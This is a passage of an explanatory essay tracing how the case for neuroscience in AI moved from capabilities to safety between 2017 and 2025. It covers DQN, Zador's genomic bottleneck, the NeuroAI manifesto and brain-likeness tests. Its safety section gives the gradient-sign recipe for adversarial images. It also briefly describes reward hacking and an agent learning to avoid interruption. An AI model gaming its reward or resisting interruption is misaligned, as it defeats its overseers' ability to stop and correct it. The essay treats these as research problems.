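# How the case for neuroscience in AI turned from capabilities to safety, 2017 to 2025

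## NeuroAI and AI safety: the ideas and the dates

NeuroAI is research that combines neuroscience and artificial intelligence. Neuroscientists use AI models to analyse and predict brain activity, and AI researchers look to brains for ideas about how to build machines. The name also refers to a particular programme. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023) starts from the premise that learning how neurons compute will uncover the basic ingredients of intelligence, which engineers can then use to build better AI.

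From 2017 to 2023, the best-known papers arguing for neuroscience in AI focused on making AI more capable. In November 2024, a group that included some of the same people published a long roadmap for using neuroscience to make AI safe. Matthew Botvinick co-wrote the first of the earlier papers, a 2017 review, and also a 2023 manifesto. Adam Marblestone and Andreas Tolias co-wrote the manifesto and the 2024 roadmap. In 2025, Marblestone and Andrew Payne, who also co-wrote the roadmap, asked the US Congress to fund maps of whole mammalian brains, citing AI alignment as one reason. How much of the science changed along with the stated purpose is disputed.

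### Networks and rewards

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers in it. Its building block began as a crude picture of a nerve cell: Chance, Aimone and colleagues (2020), in *Crossing the Cleft*, trace the influence back to the perceptron, which they describe as little more than a simple model of a biological neuron. Such a unit takes several inputs, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed rule:

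output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is a constant, and f might be a simple rule such as "give zero if the sum is negative, otherwise give the sum". Engineers arrange thousands or millions of these units in layers, so the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. In an image classifier, the first inputs are the brightness of each pixel, and the final outputs are scores for each possible label, such as "dog" or "teapot".

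A training program sets the network's weights, which start out random. It feeds the network a labelled photograph and computes a number, the loss, that measures how far the output was from the right answer. It then uses calculus to find whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would lower the loss. The program nudges all the weights accordingly and moves to the next photograph, repeating this millions of times. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are first trained in much the same way, except that the task is to predict the next piece of a text. The result is a function that often works very well, but its makers can't simply read it, because it consists of millions or billions of unlabelled numbers.

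A living neuron is much messier than an artificial one. It communicates in brief electrical spikes, and Zador and colleagues note that its connections can be so unreliable that only one message in ten gets across. Nobody knows which of these details matter for intelligence and which an engineer can ignore. In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, the preprint of the manifesto, Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022) call this the greatest challenge their programme faces.

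Training on labelled photographs requires someone to supply the right answers. Reinforcement learning does without them. An agent, meaning a program that chooses actions, acts in some environment, and after each action it receives a number, the reward. It learns to pick actions that bring in more reward over time. In the usual formulation it maximises the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less.

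The standard illustration of learning from reward is DQN, an agent from the AI company DeepMind. *AI and Neuroscience* (Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick, 2017) describes how DQN learned a range of Atari video games to a superhuman level from only the raw pixels and the score, which was its reward signal. No one programmed in what a ball or a paddle was. The idea of learning from reward came from psychologists' theories of how animals learn. Machine learning researchers developed it, and neuroscientists then used the developed version to explain how dopamine neurons fire.

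The reward signal is a stand-in for what the designers want, and it can be a poor one. In a video game, the score and the aim of the game mostly agree. A chatbot has no score, so companies create one by having people rate its answers, then train it to give the kind of answers that people rated well. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne call this method a workaround and base their proposal on a comparison with mammals, whose brains produce several reward signals at once, which sometimes compete.

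### Capability, safety and alignment

A capability is something a system can do, such as translate a contract or steer a car. Work on capabilities enables systems to do more tasks, do harder ones, or do them more cheaply. Work on safety deals with the harm a system might do while performing those tasks.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) defines AI safety as research towards AI systems that help humanity and don't harm it, and "technical AI safety" as the part that looks for technical solutions rather than policies. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses "AI safety" for the technical part alone. According to its briefing, the field exists because builders of machine learning systems can't guarantee that failure will be extremely rare, as aircraft engineers can after validating a design. Their systems can therefore fail in situations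 that nobody foresaw.

Mineault and colleagues distinguish the harms of today's limited systems, such as bias and fake content, from the possible harms of future agents that act with partial or full autonomy, including people losing control of them. They focus mainly on the future agents. They call today's limited systems "prosaic AI", which can be confusing because alignment researchers use the same phrase for advanced, potentially extremely powerful AI built by extending current machine learning methods, with no new theory of intelligence.

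Alignment is the part of safety concerned with making AI systems pursue what people intend. An aligned system can still be unsafe. A diagnostic program that aims for a correct diagnosis can fail when the hospital buys a new scanner, and a system that faithfully does what its user intends can help that user break into a bank. Alignment researchers worry most about a highly capable system that pursues something its makers never wanted.

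Capability and safety also overlap. Pushmeet Kohli, a research leader at DeepMind, argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that robustness is part of designing AI, just as a firm that builds a bridge doesn't leave it to a separate team to make sure the bridge stays up. He has a point, since a car that brakes correctly in fog is both safer and a better car. Still, some work mostly serves one or the other. A cheaper way to train a large model does little for safety on its own, and a tool for inspecting a finished model need not make that model more capable. Mineault and colleagues accept the distinction enough to prefer approaches that improve safety without drastically raising capability.

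### Robustness, specification and assurance

In 2018 Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind divided technical safety into three kinds of problem, and others adopted the division. The programme for *Safe Machine Learning*, a workshop at ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, credits them and sorts its topics the same way. CSET uses the same three headings, as do Mineault and colleagues.

Robustness means coping with unexpected inputs. Zador and colleagues give an everyday example, though they use it to argue for more flexible AI and don't present it as a safety issue. A self-driving car has learned that crates falling off trucks are dangerous, and an empty plastic bag blows out of the car in front. Because nothing in its training taught it what a plastic bag is, the car may swerve violently to avoid it, which on a motorway is far more dangerous than letting the bag hit the windscreen.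 Mineault and colleagues add that a robust system keeps track of its own uncertainty, so that it can slow down or ask for help when it isn't sure what to do.

Specification means stating the right goal, which is hard because people leave most of what they want unsaid. A household robot told to take the quickest route across the living room may break a vase that nobody told it to avoid. The workshop's organisers class this as a side effect and list it beside reward hacking, where a system collects the reward without doing the intended job. Most of what people call alignment falls under specification.

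Assurance means checking that a system works as intended, both before release and while it runs. For example, a program that finds pneumonia on chest X-rays may score well in tests by detecting disease in the lungs, or by detecting a stamp that marks X-rays from the emergency ward, where patients are sicker. The test score can't distinguish between the two, so someone has to examine the program's inner workings, as interpretability researchers do, or watch its errors closely once it is in use. The workshop's organisers also include the off switch under assurance. An agent that loses reward whenever someone interrupts it may learn to avoid interruption, and then the people in charge can't rely on being able to stop it.

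These headings are for sorting research, and a single accident can belong under all of them. The car that swerves for the plastic bag has met something unfamiliar, but its designers may also have penalised every collision equally, even with objects that are harmless to hit, and its testers failed to catch either problem. Mineault and colleagues needed an extra label, "simulation", for plans to copy a whole brain or mind, which fit the scheme badly because a faithful copy would have all of the original's safety-relevant properties at once.

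### The chihuahua and the microwave

Adversarial examples are a failure of robustness that comes up often in this literature. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. Mineault and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a chihuahua. After an imperceptible change, ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, confidently labels the dog a microwave.

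How can an invisible change do that? To a classifier of this kind a photograph is a list of numbers, typically 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or about 150,000 numbers. The attacker runs a version of the training procedure with the roles swapped. In training, the image stays fixed and the weights move. In the attack the weights stay fixed and the image moves. For each of the 150,000 numbers, calculus gives the direction that makes "microwave" a better answer, and the attacker shifts every number by the same tiny amount ε in that direction. In symbols, the simplest recipe is

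x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, "microwave"))

where x is the original image, x′ the altered one, and L the loss that the network would incur if "microwave" were the correct label. Each shift is too small to see. But they all push the same way, and they add up. For a single unit with n inputs and weights of average size m, the sum inside the unit moves by ε · m · n, and when n is 150,000 even a very small ε goes a long way.

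This method requires access to the model's weights. Attackers without that access can still find the boundary between two labels by repeatedly submitting slightly different images and comparing the answers. Mineault and colleagues point to similar vulnerabilities in large language models and in KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human.

They also pass on an explanation of why networks are like this. Some patterns in a photograph, such as the shape of an ear, still indicate "dog" when the picture changes a little. Others predict the label just as well on the training photographs but stop working after the slightest change. These fragile patterns are far more numerous, and ordinary training rewards accuracy on photographs like those already seen, so it does not favor the sturdy patterns.

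The definition uses human vision as the standard. The altered photograph counts as a failure only because a person still sees a chihuahua in it. This is why neuroscientists thought they might be able to help.

### Who a manifesto is for

A research manifesto argues that a field deserves more people and money. A roadmap also lists what to do and what it would take. Their readers include people who control budgets and people who are choosing a career, while the main readers of an ordinary scientific paper are other specialists deciding whether to believe a result.

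In a section of their 2022 preprint headed "What we need", Zador and colleagues openly ask for a new generation of researchers trained in both engineering and neuroscience, for basic research on neural computation, and for a shared computing platform, which they compare to a particle accelerator or a large telescope. The call for new researchers drew some response. Luppi, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) discuss training from the trainees' side in *Trainees’ perspectives and recommendations for catalyzing the next generation of NeuroAI researchers*, a title that echoes the preprint's. Mineault and colleagues name two audiences: neuroscientists who might contribute to AI safety, and AI safety funders who might pay for neuroscience. Marblestone and Payne, writing for Congress, ask for an extra $30 million a year over five years for the National Science Foundation.

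In December 2024, Payne (2024) used *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* to announce a technology for mapping the connections between brain cells. He described such maps as a critical need for "making more human-like AI", treating brain disorders and simulating brain circuits. Eight months later, in an essay, he and Marblestone presented maps of mammalian brains as a reference design for AI systems with trustworthy motives. Their publisher, the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), lists the essay under "Accelerating Science" in its collection *The Launch Sequence*, rather than under the collection's "Strengthening Security" heading.

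The safety argument may still be sincere. A brain map could serve psychiatrists, chip designers and alignment researchers, and applicants for funding lead with the use that the funder cares about. Marblestone and Payne also have a stake, which they disclose. Marblestone co-founded the organisation that launched E11 Bio, the brain-mapping venture that Payne runs. The word "safety" in a title is therefore weak evidence of what a project would do, and the proposed experiments and tools are better evidence.

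### Dates

- July 2017: Hassabis and colleagues publish the review *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* in the journal *Neuron*.
- 2019: Anthony Zador publishes *A critique of pure learning* in *Nature Communications*.
- October 2022: Zador and colleagues post the NeuroAI manifesto as a preprint.
- March 2023: The journal version of the manifesto appears in *Nature Communications*.
- November 2024: Mineault and colleagues post the safety roadmap, which they revise in April 2025.
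- August 2025: IFP publishes the connectome proposal by Marblestone and Payne.

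## The case that neuroscience should guide AI capabilities

Between 2017 and 2023, the argument that neuroscience should guide AI capabilities grew from advice on where to look for ideas into a research programme with a grand challenge and a request for public funding. It starts from the claim that good designs for intelligent machines are rare and that the brain is one. Later papers added that much of what makes this design work is present at birth, and that engineers could recover it by building artificial animals, starting with simple ones.

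### One working example

Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, treat building human-level AI as a search through an enormous space of possible machines, covering every architecture and learning rule. Almost all of these machines would do nothing of interest, and they expect the few with human-like general intelligence to be very sparse. They recommend studying closely how the human brain works because it is the only existing proof that the space contains a solution.

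The argument requires good designs to be rare, but it doesn't require the brain to be the best or only one. If good designs were common, engineers would find one by trial and error. Nobody has measured how rare they are, and it can't be inferred from the brain alone, because people would have that single example to study whether there were one kind of solution or millions.

Neuroscience could help with the search in two ways. It could suggest new mechanisms of biological computation to try building into machines, and it could validate algorithms that engineers already have. If a laboratory is deciding whether to keep funding an algorithm that almost works, the discovery that the same algorithm is central to how the brain functions is a reason to continue. Validation would be valuable even if neuroscience never gave engineers a new idea.

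Hassabis and colleagues do not require a machine to resemble a brain closely. They follow the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses to solve it, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. They are interested mainly in the problem and the procedure, unlike projects that try to mimic neural circuits in detail. They also define neuroscience broadly enough to include psychology and the study of behaviour. This helps their case, because some of their best examples come from experiments that did not examine the brain.

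### From conditioned animals to Atari

Reinforcement learning is one of those examples. Animals show an effect called second-order conditioning. A dog learns that a bell means food, and then that a light means the bell, and it comes to value the light although the light never came with food. Temporal-difference learning, the method behind much of reinforcement learning, reproduces this. The program keeps a prediction V of the future reward to expect in each situation, and after every step it computes an error:

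δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the old situation, s′ the new one, r the reward just received, and γ the discount for delay. When the light comes on and the bell follows, r is zero but V(bell) is already high, so δ is positive and the program raises V(light). The program learns from the difference between successive predictions, without waiting for the food. Neuroscientists later found that the firing of dopamine neurons largely matches δ, which is the kind of validation Hassabis and colleagues have in mind.

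Convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the 2010s, took their structure from recordings of single cells in the visual cortex. Some of those cells filter the image for a simple feature, and others pool the results, so they respond to the feature anywhere in a small region. A convolutional network slides the same small filters over the whole image, pools neighbouring responses, and repeats both steps in successive layers.

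DeepMind's engineers borrowed a more specific idea from neuroscience for DQN, an agent that plays games. An agent that learns only from what is currently on the screen sees thousands of nearly identical frames in a row, which makes its training unstable. DQN therefore stores past experiences and trains on them again later, out of order. This method, called "experience replay", came from a theory of mammalian memory in which the hippocampus records events after a single exposure and replays them during sleep or rest, and the neocortex learns slowly from the replays. Hassabis and colleagues call DQN's store "a very primitive hippocampus".

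Another loan deals with forgetting. A network that learns task A and then task B usually overwrites the weights that it needed for A. In mice, learning enlarges some of the tiny spines on which neurons receive their connections. The enlarged spines persist for months, and when experimenters erase those changes, the animals forget the task. The corresponding algorithm, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

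L(w) = L_B(w) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

L_B is the loss on task B, wᵢ* is the value of weight i after training on task A, and Fᵢ measures how much task A depends on that weight. The constant λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The penalty acts like a spring pulling each weight back toward its old value, and the spring is stiffer for weights that matter more to task A.

Hassabis and colleagues also give examples from attention and working memory, though some show a weaker link to neuroscience. They find "close parallels" between models of working memory and the LSTM, a network that can hold information until it is needed, but similarity doesn't show that the LSTM came from neuroscience. They concede that neuroscience has rarely provided a finished solution, and has more often suggested a question and a first lead. Several of the systems they describe came from DeepMind, their own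 laboratory, so they are well placed to say where the ideas came from, but this doesn't show whether engineers would have found the same methods without studying the brain.

Hassabis and colleagues name abilities that people have and the AI systems of 2017 mostly lacked: an intuitive grasp of physical objects, learning from a handful of examples, carrying knowledge over to unfamiliar settings, and planning by imagining what might happen. A person can see one example of an unfamiliar handwritten character and pick out new instances of it, a task that was hard for classical AI. The brain offers some leads on planning. When a rat pauses at a fork in a maze, activity in its hippocampus resembles the activity that occurs when it runs down each path, as though the rat were trying them out. The brain offered much less help with carrying knowledge over to new settings. They say that nobody knows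 how people or other animals do this at a high level, so engineers in 2017 had no known mechanism to copy.

In 2017, Hassabis and colleagues also proposed "virtual brain analytics", which means using neuroscientists' methods on artificial networks: recording from single units, deleting parts to see what fails, and mapping what each unit responds to. AI researchers are well placed to do this because they can access and change every component of a network. This work falls under what DeepMind's safety researchers would call assurance a year later, but Hassabis and colleagues presented it as a way to find out what drives successful learning. They expected it to become a routine part of developing algorithms.

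### The genomic bottleneck

Hassabis and colleagues thought the most useful thing to take from brains was better ways of learning. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, thinks this emphasis is mistaken. He begins by noting that AI systems train on far more labelled data than children get. Researchers had trained one system to answer questions about pictures using more than ten million labelled examples. A child would have to ask a question every three seconds, day and night, for about a year to collect as many. Many AI researchers, including LeCun, concluded that children must have a very powerful way of learning from unlabelled experience.

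Zador doubts that this is a complete explanation, because many animals have hardly any time to learn. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. His best evidence comes from deer mice. Closely related species dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity. Pups raised by a mother of another species still grow up to dig burrows like those of their biological parents, so no learning algorithm can explain the difference.

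Natural selection favours such head starts. If two species have the same adult abilities, but one performs at 98 per cent of its adult level at birth while the other starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to learn the rest, more of the first species will survive the month. Learning is useful when the environment changes too quickly for evolution to keep up, so most animals combine inborn and learned behaviour. An animal that eats fruit may have an inborn tendency to look for trees, but it must learn where the local trees are.

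If so much is inborn, the genome has to encode it. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections (synapses). Specifying the target neuron of one connection takes log₂ 302, or about 8.2 bits, so listing all the connections takes roughly 58,000 bits, or about 7 kilobytes. A genome can easily hold that much, and genetically identical worms do have largely the same wiring.

The same sum for a human being, with Zador's round numbers, goes like this:

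- Neurons: 10¹¹, with at least 10³ synapses each, so 10¹⁴ synapses.
- Bits needed to name one target: log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37.
- Bits needed for the whole list: 37 × 10¹⁴ = 3.7 × 10¹⁵.
- Bits in the genome: 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides at 2 bits each, or 6 × 10⁹.

The list of connections is about 600,000 times too long to fit in the genome, even if the genome did nothing but describe the brain. Zador puts the gap at "at least six orders of magnitude", which rounds up slightly but leaves out the extra bits needed to specify the strength of each connection. With any reasonable choice of numbers, human DNA can't contain a wiring diagram of the brain, so it must contain rules for growing the connections.

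Short rules can produce a lot of wiring. "Connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" would wire up a grid of any size, though it wouldn't produce a very useful brain. Zador suggests that the need for brevity may even be an advantage, for the same reason that statisticians distrust complicated curves. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but a curve with five adjustable numbers can pass through all four points and then give 42. A model with too much freedom can fit past data perfectly and still predict nonsense. Likewise, a small genome has no room for special solutions to every past situation, so natural selection has to favour wiring rules that work in many. Zador points out that the marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times larger than ours, so human DNA could have been longer, and its size may be "a feature rather than a bug".

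Zador's argument suggests building AI with two nested loops. An outer loop, modeled on evolution, searches for compact rules that generate a network, and an inner loop trains the resulting network. Engineers already reuse networks by starting a new task with the weights learned on another. But they usually pass on all or most of the weights, whereas animals pass on only what fits in the genome. Zador expects this tighter limit to produce starting points that suit a wider range of tasks. He also wants engineers to search over wiring patterns, which neuroscientists might find directly in maps of brain tissue.

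The bottleneck means that the genome can't list every connection in the brain, but it doesn't show that inherited rules supply all the unlisted detail. Some of that detail could come from experience or chance. The deer mice and the colts show that complicated behaviour can be inborn, but they are weaker evidence about humans, whom Zador himself calls outliers for how long they spend learning.

He also weakens his opening complaint by pointing out that a network starts with random weights, so its training has to supply what an animal gets from evolution as well as what it learns in its lifetime. He says "supervised evolution" would be about as good a name for this as supervised learning. If so, ten million examples are not obviously too many, since they should be compared with the experience of all the animal's ancestors. Large training sets then look like a reasonable way to make up for the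 lack of a genome.

Zador still ends with a much stronger claim than Hassabis and colleagues made in 2017. He argues that what people call general intelligence is a specialised set of human abilities, and that only a machine structured similarly to a brain will match it. This makes resemblance to biology close to a requirement, whereas Hassabis and colleagues had called it a guide. The 2019 paper is an argument with no experiment of its own, and it gives little direct support for going that far.

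### Twenty-seven signatures

The 2023 manifesto has 27 authors. Most are neuroscientists, but they include Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two of the founders of modern deep learning. Their involvement makes it hard to dismiss the manifesto as neuroscientists lobbying for neuroscience, but it is not evidence that the programme would work.

Zador and colleagues repeat the history of neural networks and reinforcement learning, and complain that AI researchers now mostly draw on brain science that is decades old. Then they describe what AI still can't do. Programs can beat anyone at chess, but no robot can reliably walk to the shelf, take down the chess set, lay out the pieces and move them during a game. No machine can build a nest or care for young. In 2019 Zador had written that artificial networks couldn't approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense. By 2023 he and his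 colleagues were comparing AI with a four-year-old in sensing and moving instead, and they acknowledged that language models could hold surprisingly cogent conversations.

The next complaint is that AI systems are brittle. A program that plays the video game *Breakout* better than any person may fail when someone changes the rules slightly or alters a few pixels. Zador and colleagues attribute this to such programs learning a mapping from pixels to joystick movements, which need not involve any notion of a ball or a wall. Their car that swerves for a plastic bag has the same problem. They argue that animals cope better with the unfamiliar because evolution and early experience have given them a general grasp of how the physical world behaves.

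They also object to how much energy AI uses. Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the same energy could power it for some 5,700 years. They offer two explanations. First, large language models pass information forward through very big stacks of layers, while brains use loops that feed activity back, which lets them handle sequences with less machinery. Second, a neuron uses most of its energy when it sends a spike, which a typical cell in the cortex may do less than once a second.

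It is a little unfair, though, to compare all the energy used to train a machine with the energy used to run a brain, because by Zador's own 2019 argument the brain is already largely built at birth. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to build it, and nobody has added up the energy used by all the animals that lived and died in that time. A fairer test would compare the energy that a trained machine and a developed brain use to do the same job.

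Zador and colleagues propose dual training in neuroscience and AI, a shared computing platform and basic research. Decades passed between the discovery of how the visual cortex is organised and the use of convolutional networks, and they suspect the gap would have been shorter if more people had known both fields. Funders have mostly paid for neuroscience training to improve health or to understand the brain for its own sake. Luppi and colleagues, writing as trainees, considered dual training the first priority of the three. Zador and colleagues include the platform because training one network to control one simulated body can take days on specialised hardware, and their programme would need many bodies over many generations. The basic research would ask how a hundred billion neurons of a thousand types work together as one system. Existing American grants support separate groups with separate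 questions, so Zador and colleagues suggest a central effort, perhaps with its own agency.

### The embodied Turing test

The platform's single goal would be to test what a machine can do with a body. In Alan Turing's 1950 test, by contrast, a judge holds a typed conversation with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Zador and colleagues think language models' success partly reflects how readily people attribute intelligence to anything that talks.

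Each species has its own version. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through the trees. Put together from the manifesto's description, a test would run roughly like this:

1. Researchers choose a species and record how the living animal behaves, using three-dimensional video and, where they have one, an ethogram, which is a catalogue of everything the species does.
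2. They build a body for the artificial animal. It can be a robot, but a simulated one with bones, muscles and tendons in a physics simulator is cheaper and can run in thousands of copies.
3. They develop a controller, the AI that turns what the body senses into movements. Recordings from real brains and maps of their connections can guide its design.
4. They put the artificial animal through the species' tasks and compare it with the real one. It passes if nobody can distinguish its behaviour from the living animal's.

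Zador and colleagues would begin with worms, then move on to flies and fish, and finally to rodents and primates. Neuroscientists already study all of these animals, so the data exist or soon will. The order also follows evolution. Nearly every animal, including worms, moves towards food and away from threats. More complex animals also combine smell with sight, return to places they remember, and weigh food against danger. Each stage would build on the controller from the previous one.

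The ladder is a bet that building an artificial mouse is most of the work, because evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the mouse and comparatively little time to get from there to humans. Modern humans appeared only a few hundred thousand years ago, and as Zador pointed out in 2019, there is no evidence that human brains use any fundamental principle that a mouse's brain lacks. The manifesto adds that once a system reproduces one species faithfully, adapting it to others, even to humans, "may be straightforward".

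The argument from evolutionary time is the weakest part of the case. The time evolution took to produce an ability is a poor measure of how hard engineers will find it, because engineers don't have to proceed in the same order, and they haven't. By the manifesto's own account, machines were conversing fluently while nobody had come close to building an artificial mouse. Zador and colleagues reply that the conversation lacks a grounding in the physical world, and that the gaps show up in causal reasoning and physical common sense. That was a fair description of language models in early 2023, but it could stop being true if newer models no longer make these errors.

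The pass mark is also vague, because Zador and colleagues don't specify who judges, for how long, or how much of an animal's life the test must cover. They want researchers to be free to adapt the test to their interests, such as social behaviour or long-term memory, but they also want it standardised enough for laboratories to compete on it. An artificial beaver that built better dams than any real beaver would fail, since anyone could tell it apart from the animal. An engineer who wanted dams would still be delighted with it, while a neuroscientist would want to know why it never made a beaver's mistakes. Zador and colleagues wanted the test both to guide work on more capable machines and to set a standard for faithful models of animals, but these aims conflict once a machine outperforms the animal. When Mineault and colleagues took up the test in their safety roadmap, they used it to judge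 copies of animals, where the aim is faithfulness.

### Virtual animals in 2025

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) surveyed attempts to reproduce whole nervous systems in a computer and shows roughly how far they had got by September of that year.

| Animal | What researchers had achieved |
|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | A complete connectome; models with a simulated body that reproduce specific behaviours |
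| Fruit fly | Several complete adult connectomes; whole-brain models that reproduce the known dynamics of some circuits |
| Larval zebrafish | Recordings of activity in nearly the whole brain; several brains imaged in full, with human correction of the maps still under way |
| Mouse | Recordings of activity from about a million neurons in the cortex; no complete connectome |
| Human | Simulations that approach the brain in scale, with heavily simplified neurons |

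A worm model that reproduces specific behaviours is an achievement, but it is still far from behaving like a worm in every respect. Most models of larger animals lack a realistic body and surroundings, or leave out the slow chemical signals that alter how whole circuits respond. Zanichelli and colleagues also find that the field has no standard way of evaluating its models, two and a half years after the manifesto proposed one. They want tests that include behaviour in a body and responses to controlled disturbances. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly on brain emulation.

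Most of the work in the table starts from biological wiring, but the embodied Turing test doesn't require it. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which matches them by reproducing their internal causes. A simulation would be enough to pass the test. For example, an artificial squirrel trained by trial and error, on an architecture with no resemblance to a squirrel's brain, would pass if it moved like a squirrel.

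### A test for the inside of the head

Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, object to testing behavior alone. They want a model's internal activity to match a brain's as well, because two systems can behave identically for quite different internal reasons. Since no two brains match perfectly, they propose that a model should differ from a brain no more than one brain differs from another.

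Suppose researchers show the same pictures to several monkeys and to a model, and record the neural responses Xᵢ of each monkey i and the activity X_m of the model. They choose a measure M of how far apart two sets of responses are, and compute two collections of numbers:

Δ_organism = {M(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) : i ≠ j}

Δ_model = {M(X_m, Xᵢ)}

The first collection contains the distances between monkeys, and the second contains the distances from the model to each monkey. A statistical test then compares the two. The model passes if they don't differ significantly and if its distances aren't systematically larger, as measured by a summary such as the median. To model the whole organism, it must also match the behaviour.

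By this standard, models of some brain areas have come close. In a part of the monkey visual system involved in recognising objects, the best models agree with an animal about 90 per cent as well as another animal does, and results for the mouse visual cortex are similar. Models of hearing, language and physical understanding fall well short, and no model of a whole organism passes. Feather and colleagues take the good scores partly as a sign that the older tests have become too easy and that the field needs new ones.

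A weakness of the pass rule is that it counts failure to find a difference in the model's favor, and a small study will often fail to find one. With three monkeys, there are three distances between monkeys and three between the model and the monkeys. A common two-sided rank test comparing three numbers with three others can't give a p-value below 0.1, so at the usual threshold of 0.05 no model could fail it, however unlike a monkey it was. Only the comparison of medians could then rule a model out. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that poor data can make the test too lenient, and recommend checking how the agreement between animals changes as researchers record more neurons and show more pictures.

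The new criterion settles the ambiguity about the beaver. Feather and colleagues say that a model with superhuman abilities generally doesn't count as brain-like, because people could easily tell it apart from a human. Their test measures likeness, so a company that wants the most capable system has no particular reason to pass it. They also report that training on more data has brought vision models closer to human behaviour, but that more data alone doesn't seem enough to bring them closer to neural activity. This counts against Zador's claim that only a machine built like a brain can do what people do, because if behaviour converges while the internal workings stay different, there is more than one way to produce that behaviour.

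### Ethics, oversight and a changed sentence

The manifesto says very little about safety. Its call for new training programmes includes a hope that researchers will be "equipped with the ethical tools" to make AI benefit society. It also says that government investment should come with "oversight of project milestones, commercialization support, ethics, and big bets on innovative ideas", but this oversight is of the project's progress, which is ordinary grant management. The word "alignment" appears once, for the poor fit between neuroscience and AI as academic fields. The manifesto presents brittleness, which safety researchers would class as a robustness problem, as an obstacle to more flexible and useful machines.

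Even the hope about ethical tools was missing from the October 2022 preprint, in which Zador and colleagues asked only that the new training programmes produce a community that reflects the demographics of society. They ended their appeal for funding with the prospect of the US government as an international leader in AI research. In the March 2023 journal version, they replaced this with AI's potential "to benefit humanity".

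Zador and colleagues also changed the sentence about the final goal. In the preprint, they looked forward to artificial agents whose abilities "match and perhaps even surpass those of humans", but in the journal version they say only that the abilities will match. The conclusions of both versions still describe a major goal of AI as "to achieve (or exceed)" human-level intelligence, so the change may not reflect new caution, even though ChatGPT made AI a subject of public worry in the months between the two versions.

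## The machine learning objection: engineering and scale did the work

Zador and colleagues acknowledge that most engineers don't know what neuroscience contributed to AI, and that some who do know think the contributions were made long ago. The objection is that engineers found the important methods by working on engineering problems, and that the methods became powerful because data and computing power grew. On this view, neuroscience may have suggested a few ideas early on, but engineers don't need it to build the next system. Two neuroscientists, Samuel Gershman and Ankit Patel, are among those who have argued this in detail.

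### Where the ideas came from

In *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, Gershman (2024) concludes that AI researchers took only loose inspiration from the brain, and that most of the ideas went from AI to neuroscience. He responds to the manifesto's claim that neuroscience has long been an essential driver of progress in AI, and checks two of its main examples against the original papers.

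Zador and colleagues trace convolutional networks to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's recordings from the visual cortex of cats. Gershman agrees that Kunihiko Fukushima had those recordings in mind in 1980 when he designed the neocognitron, the forerunner of these networks. But the recordings contradict a key assumption of the design, that the same filters work for every part of the image. Hubel and Wiesel's cells were far less uniform. They responded to patches of the visual field that ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across, and many of the patches were lopsided. Of 45 cells, 36 responded to only one eye and 9 to either. In 1974 Hubel and Wiesel also showed that the patches grow larger away from the centre of gaze.

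The unbiological assumption did much to make the networks practical. If a network uses the same 5 by 5 pixel filter everywhere in a 224 by 224 image, it has 25 weights to learn. If every position had its own filter, as the recordings would suggest, it would have 224 × 224 × 25, or about 1.25 million.

Gershman's dates also weaken the manifesto's suggestion that convolutional networks took so long to arrive because too few people knew both neuroscience and AI. A shortage of such people could explain some of the two decades between the first recordings and the neocognitron. But Yann LeCun, who later signed the manifesto, had a network that read handwritten digits by 1989. Such networks came to dominate computer vision only once computers were faster and data sets larger, and more training in neuroscience would not have brought that about sooner.

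The other example is reinforcement learning, which Zador and colleagues say came directly from insights into animal behaviour and neural activity. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto published a model of animal conditioning in 1981 and another in 1990, both drawing on largely the same experiments. Only the second used temporal-difference learning, which Sutton had set out in 1988. Gershman argues that if the animal data had been enough to suggest the algorithm, they should have had it in 1981. Between the two models, they worked out exactly what problem a learning machine has to solve.

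The recordings of dopamine neurons came later still. Zador and colleagues cite a 1997 paper on dopamine as one of the sources of reinforcement learning, but that paper appeared nine years after Sutton published the algorithm. Another of their citations, a theory of brain function that Harry Klopf wrote in 1972, supports their claim better.

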